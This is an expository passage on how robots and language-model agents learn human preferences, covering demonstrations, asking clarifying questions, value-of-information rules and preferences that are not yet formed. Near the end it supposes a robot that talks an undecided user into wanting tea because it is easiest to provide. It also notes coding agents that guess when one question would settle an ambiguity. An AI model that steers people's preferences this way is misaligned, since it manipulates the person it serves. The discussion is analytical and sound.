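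This addresses a weakness of learning from few examples, but it makes an omission more dangerous. If Ruth also held the cup upright in every demonstration and the language model identified only the laptop as relevant, training would teach the robot to ignore the evidence about the cup. QuickLAP is safer here because it keeps the old weights for features she doesn't mention. A remark about one feature is weak evidence that she doesn't care about the others, since people tend to mention only what has gone wrong.

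### Questions from the machine

If the person doesn't offer a helpful remark, the robot can ask for one. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model interview people about what they wanted in tasks such as recommending articles. Its questions often drew out more useful information than people gave by writing their own instructions or labelling examples, and participants reported that answering took less effort. The models of 2023 are long out of date, but the study showed that a general-purpose language model could choose its own questions instead of following a fixed list.

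Choosing a question is easier if the machine can identify what a demonstration left out. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that vary from one demonstration to the next. In their example, someone shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup, always keeping it upright but passing a laptop at different distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. In their model, what her behaviour reveals about a feature depends on how much she cares about it multiplied by how much she attends to it. Her demonstrations look the same whichever of the two is near zero.

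Their method, ASQ, therefore asks.

1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this with the variation in simulations where the demonstrator did or didn't attend to that feature.
3. A language model discards features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork.
4. The robot names the features it is unsure about, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations.
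5. It relies on the new demonstrations for the features it named and on the original ones for the rest.

In simulations, ASQ generally learned the right reward faster than a robot that asked about features at random. But ASQ looks for features that vary, so it may miss one that stayed constant because the relevant situation never arose, as with the neighbour's milk.

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a real robot arm after it asked for help in one of three ways. It gave no explanation, performed the task as it currently understood it, or named the feature it was unsure about. The named feature was always the right one, so the study tested how people respond to a good question, not whether the robot could find one. The learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature, by an average of 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the whole range of rewards in the test. It fell by an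 average of 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions.

Most of that gain came from the last step of the method. When the researchers treated all the demonstrations alike, those that followed a named feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. So the question helped mainly because the robot could use it to interpret the reply. Participants focused more on the feature the robot had named, but they reported no less effort and didn't clearly prefer this way of asking. Five liked it best, and five preferred watching the robot make its mistake. Some of the second group found it easier to correct a movement they had just seen than to think about a feature in the abstract.

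### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking when its expected benefit exceeds the cost of interrupting:

benefit = average value of the best action after hearing the answer − value of the best action now

The robot used this rule to decide about the 15-dollar coffee. Bıyık and colleagues propose a similar rule for comparisons, but they measure the benefit in bits. Their robot subtracts a penalty for each question from the information it expects to gain, and it stops asking when the result is not positive for any remaining question.

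Bits are a convenient measure of what a question would teach the robot while it is learning preferences for general use, but before a particular action they can lead it to ask the wrong question. Suppose an interruption loses Ruth half a point. The robot doesn't know whether she would like the blue mug or the white one, and the right mug is worth 0.2 points to her. It also doesn't know whether she would like it to grind beans at six. As before, there is an 80 per cent chance that grinding is worth 10 points and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20.

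| Question | Uncertainty removed | Value without asking | Value after asking | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which mug?" | 1 bit | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "May I grind the beans?" | 0.72 bits | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The mug question removes more uncertainty, but only the other one is worth half a point.

Considering questions one at a time can also make the robot stop asking too early. Suppose again that Ruth takes milk only in hot coffee and iced tea, and the robot has to decide whether to add milk without knowing which drink it is for. The right decision is worth 2 points, so a guess is worth 1 on average. Learning only whether the drink is coffee or tea, or only whether it is hot or iced, leaves the guess worth 1. The robot has to consider the two questions together, because each looks worthless alone but both answers would tell it whether to add milk.

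To apply the rule, the robot must also estimate how disruptive an interruption would be, which depends on whether Ruth is washing up or on the phone. It can only calculate the benefit of questions about things it is unsure of. If it has never considered that grinding might wake her son, it will see no benefit in asking about the beans.

Language-model agents seem to have trouble with this last requirement. Most of the errors in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* came from ambiguity about which system a request meant, which one question would often have settled. In OpenAI's simulated office work, the policy on when to seek approval helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more than GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that Sol could ask but often didn't recognise when it should. Astra may be better at recognising when to ask, or it may just guess better, and the published rates don't distinguish the two. Explicitly working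 out how useful a question would be also seems to help, as it did in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' household tasks.

### When the person hasn't made up her mind

Most of these methods are designed to find a preference that exists before the exchange begins, and researchers have usually tested them in cases where the preference was already set. Palan and colleagues chose the true weights in their simulations. Abi Nader and colleagues showed participants the driving they were supposed to teach, and Merker and colleagues gave theirs a list of four objectives, so neither group had to work out what it wanted.

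Ruth may never have thought about whether she prefers oat milk or ordinary milk. Suppose she has no preference and, seven times in ten, picks whichever the robot mentions first. The robot assumes that she has a favourite, worth 2 points more to her than the other, and that β is 1. If it asks "Oat or ordinary?" on three mornings, there is a 34 per cent chance that she answers "oat" every time. The robot would then be 99.8 per cent sure that she prefers oat milk. If it had asked "Ordinary or oat?" instead, it could have become just as sure that she prefers ordinary milk. Asking more often in the same order would only increase its false confidence. Varying the order would produce conflicting answers and keep the robot unsure.

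Li and colleagues reported that their interviews brought up considerations people hadn't thought of beforehand. The questions may have reminded participants of things they already cared about or led them to form new preferences, and a transcript can't show which.

*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) drops the usual assumption that the machine starts with a fixed list of goals. A language model proposes goals in ordinary words as the conversation goes on, and the system estimates how probable each one is by having the model simulate users with different intentions. If Ruth mentions that her sister is coming to stay, the system can add "have something in for a guest who doesn't drink milk" as a possible goal. In simulated grocery shopping and housework, the system did better than one that kept no explicit record of goals.

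The method helps when the designers have left out a hypothesis, which caused much of the trouble in the earlier examples. It helps less with preferences that don't exist yet. Its simulated users worked from written profiles, so the system always had something to discover, but Ruth has no profile that settles the question of oat milk.

A more basic criticism comes from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), whose first author, Tan Zhi-Xuan, also led the work on CLIPS. It argues that people construct their preferences from underlying values and reasons, sometimes on the spot, and that some of those values can't be ranked on a single scale. Ruth may care about both her budget and the welfare of cows but have no rate at which she would trade one for the other. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that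 the people affected should agree on those standards.

A defender of the assistance game could reply that θ should stand for what Ruth would want after thinking it over. Questions would then help both her and the robot discover it. This works if any fair conversation would lead her to the same conclusion. But if one fair conversation would leave her wanting oat milk and another would leave her wanting ordinary milk, there is no single θ for the robot to infer.

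If Ruth is still making up her mind about oat milk when the robot asks, her answer is partly a decision, not just a report that can be accurate or inaccurate. What matters then is whether she had the relevant facts and was free to choose, and this changes what makes a question good. Telling her that oat milk costs more and that her son dislikes it may be the most useful thing the robot can say, though it would be wasted effort if she already had a settled preference that took this into account.

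It also creates an opportunity for manipulation. Suppose the robot makes excellent tea, worth 9 to someone who wants tea, and mediocre coffee, worth 6 to someone who wants coffee. If Ruth is undecided and the robot's wording can sway her, a robot that maximises her eventual satisfaction has a reason to talk her into tea. That does her little harm, but the robot would have the same reason to persuade her to want whatever is easiest to provide. It can't avoid this by sticking to her original preference, since she didn't have one. Standards for the role could help here. People expect a good waiter to describe the dishes honestly and not push the one the chef wants to get rid of, and they can hold him to that without knowing what any customer will order.

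A robot that takes this view should remember Ruth's reasons as well as her choices. If she chooses oat milk because it keeps longer, the robot should ask her again when the shop starts selling ordinary milk that keeps just as well. A robot that had recorded only her three answers of "oat" would keep buying oat milk.
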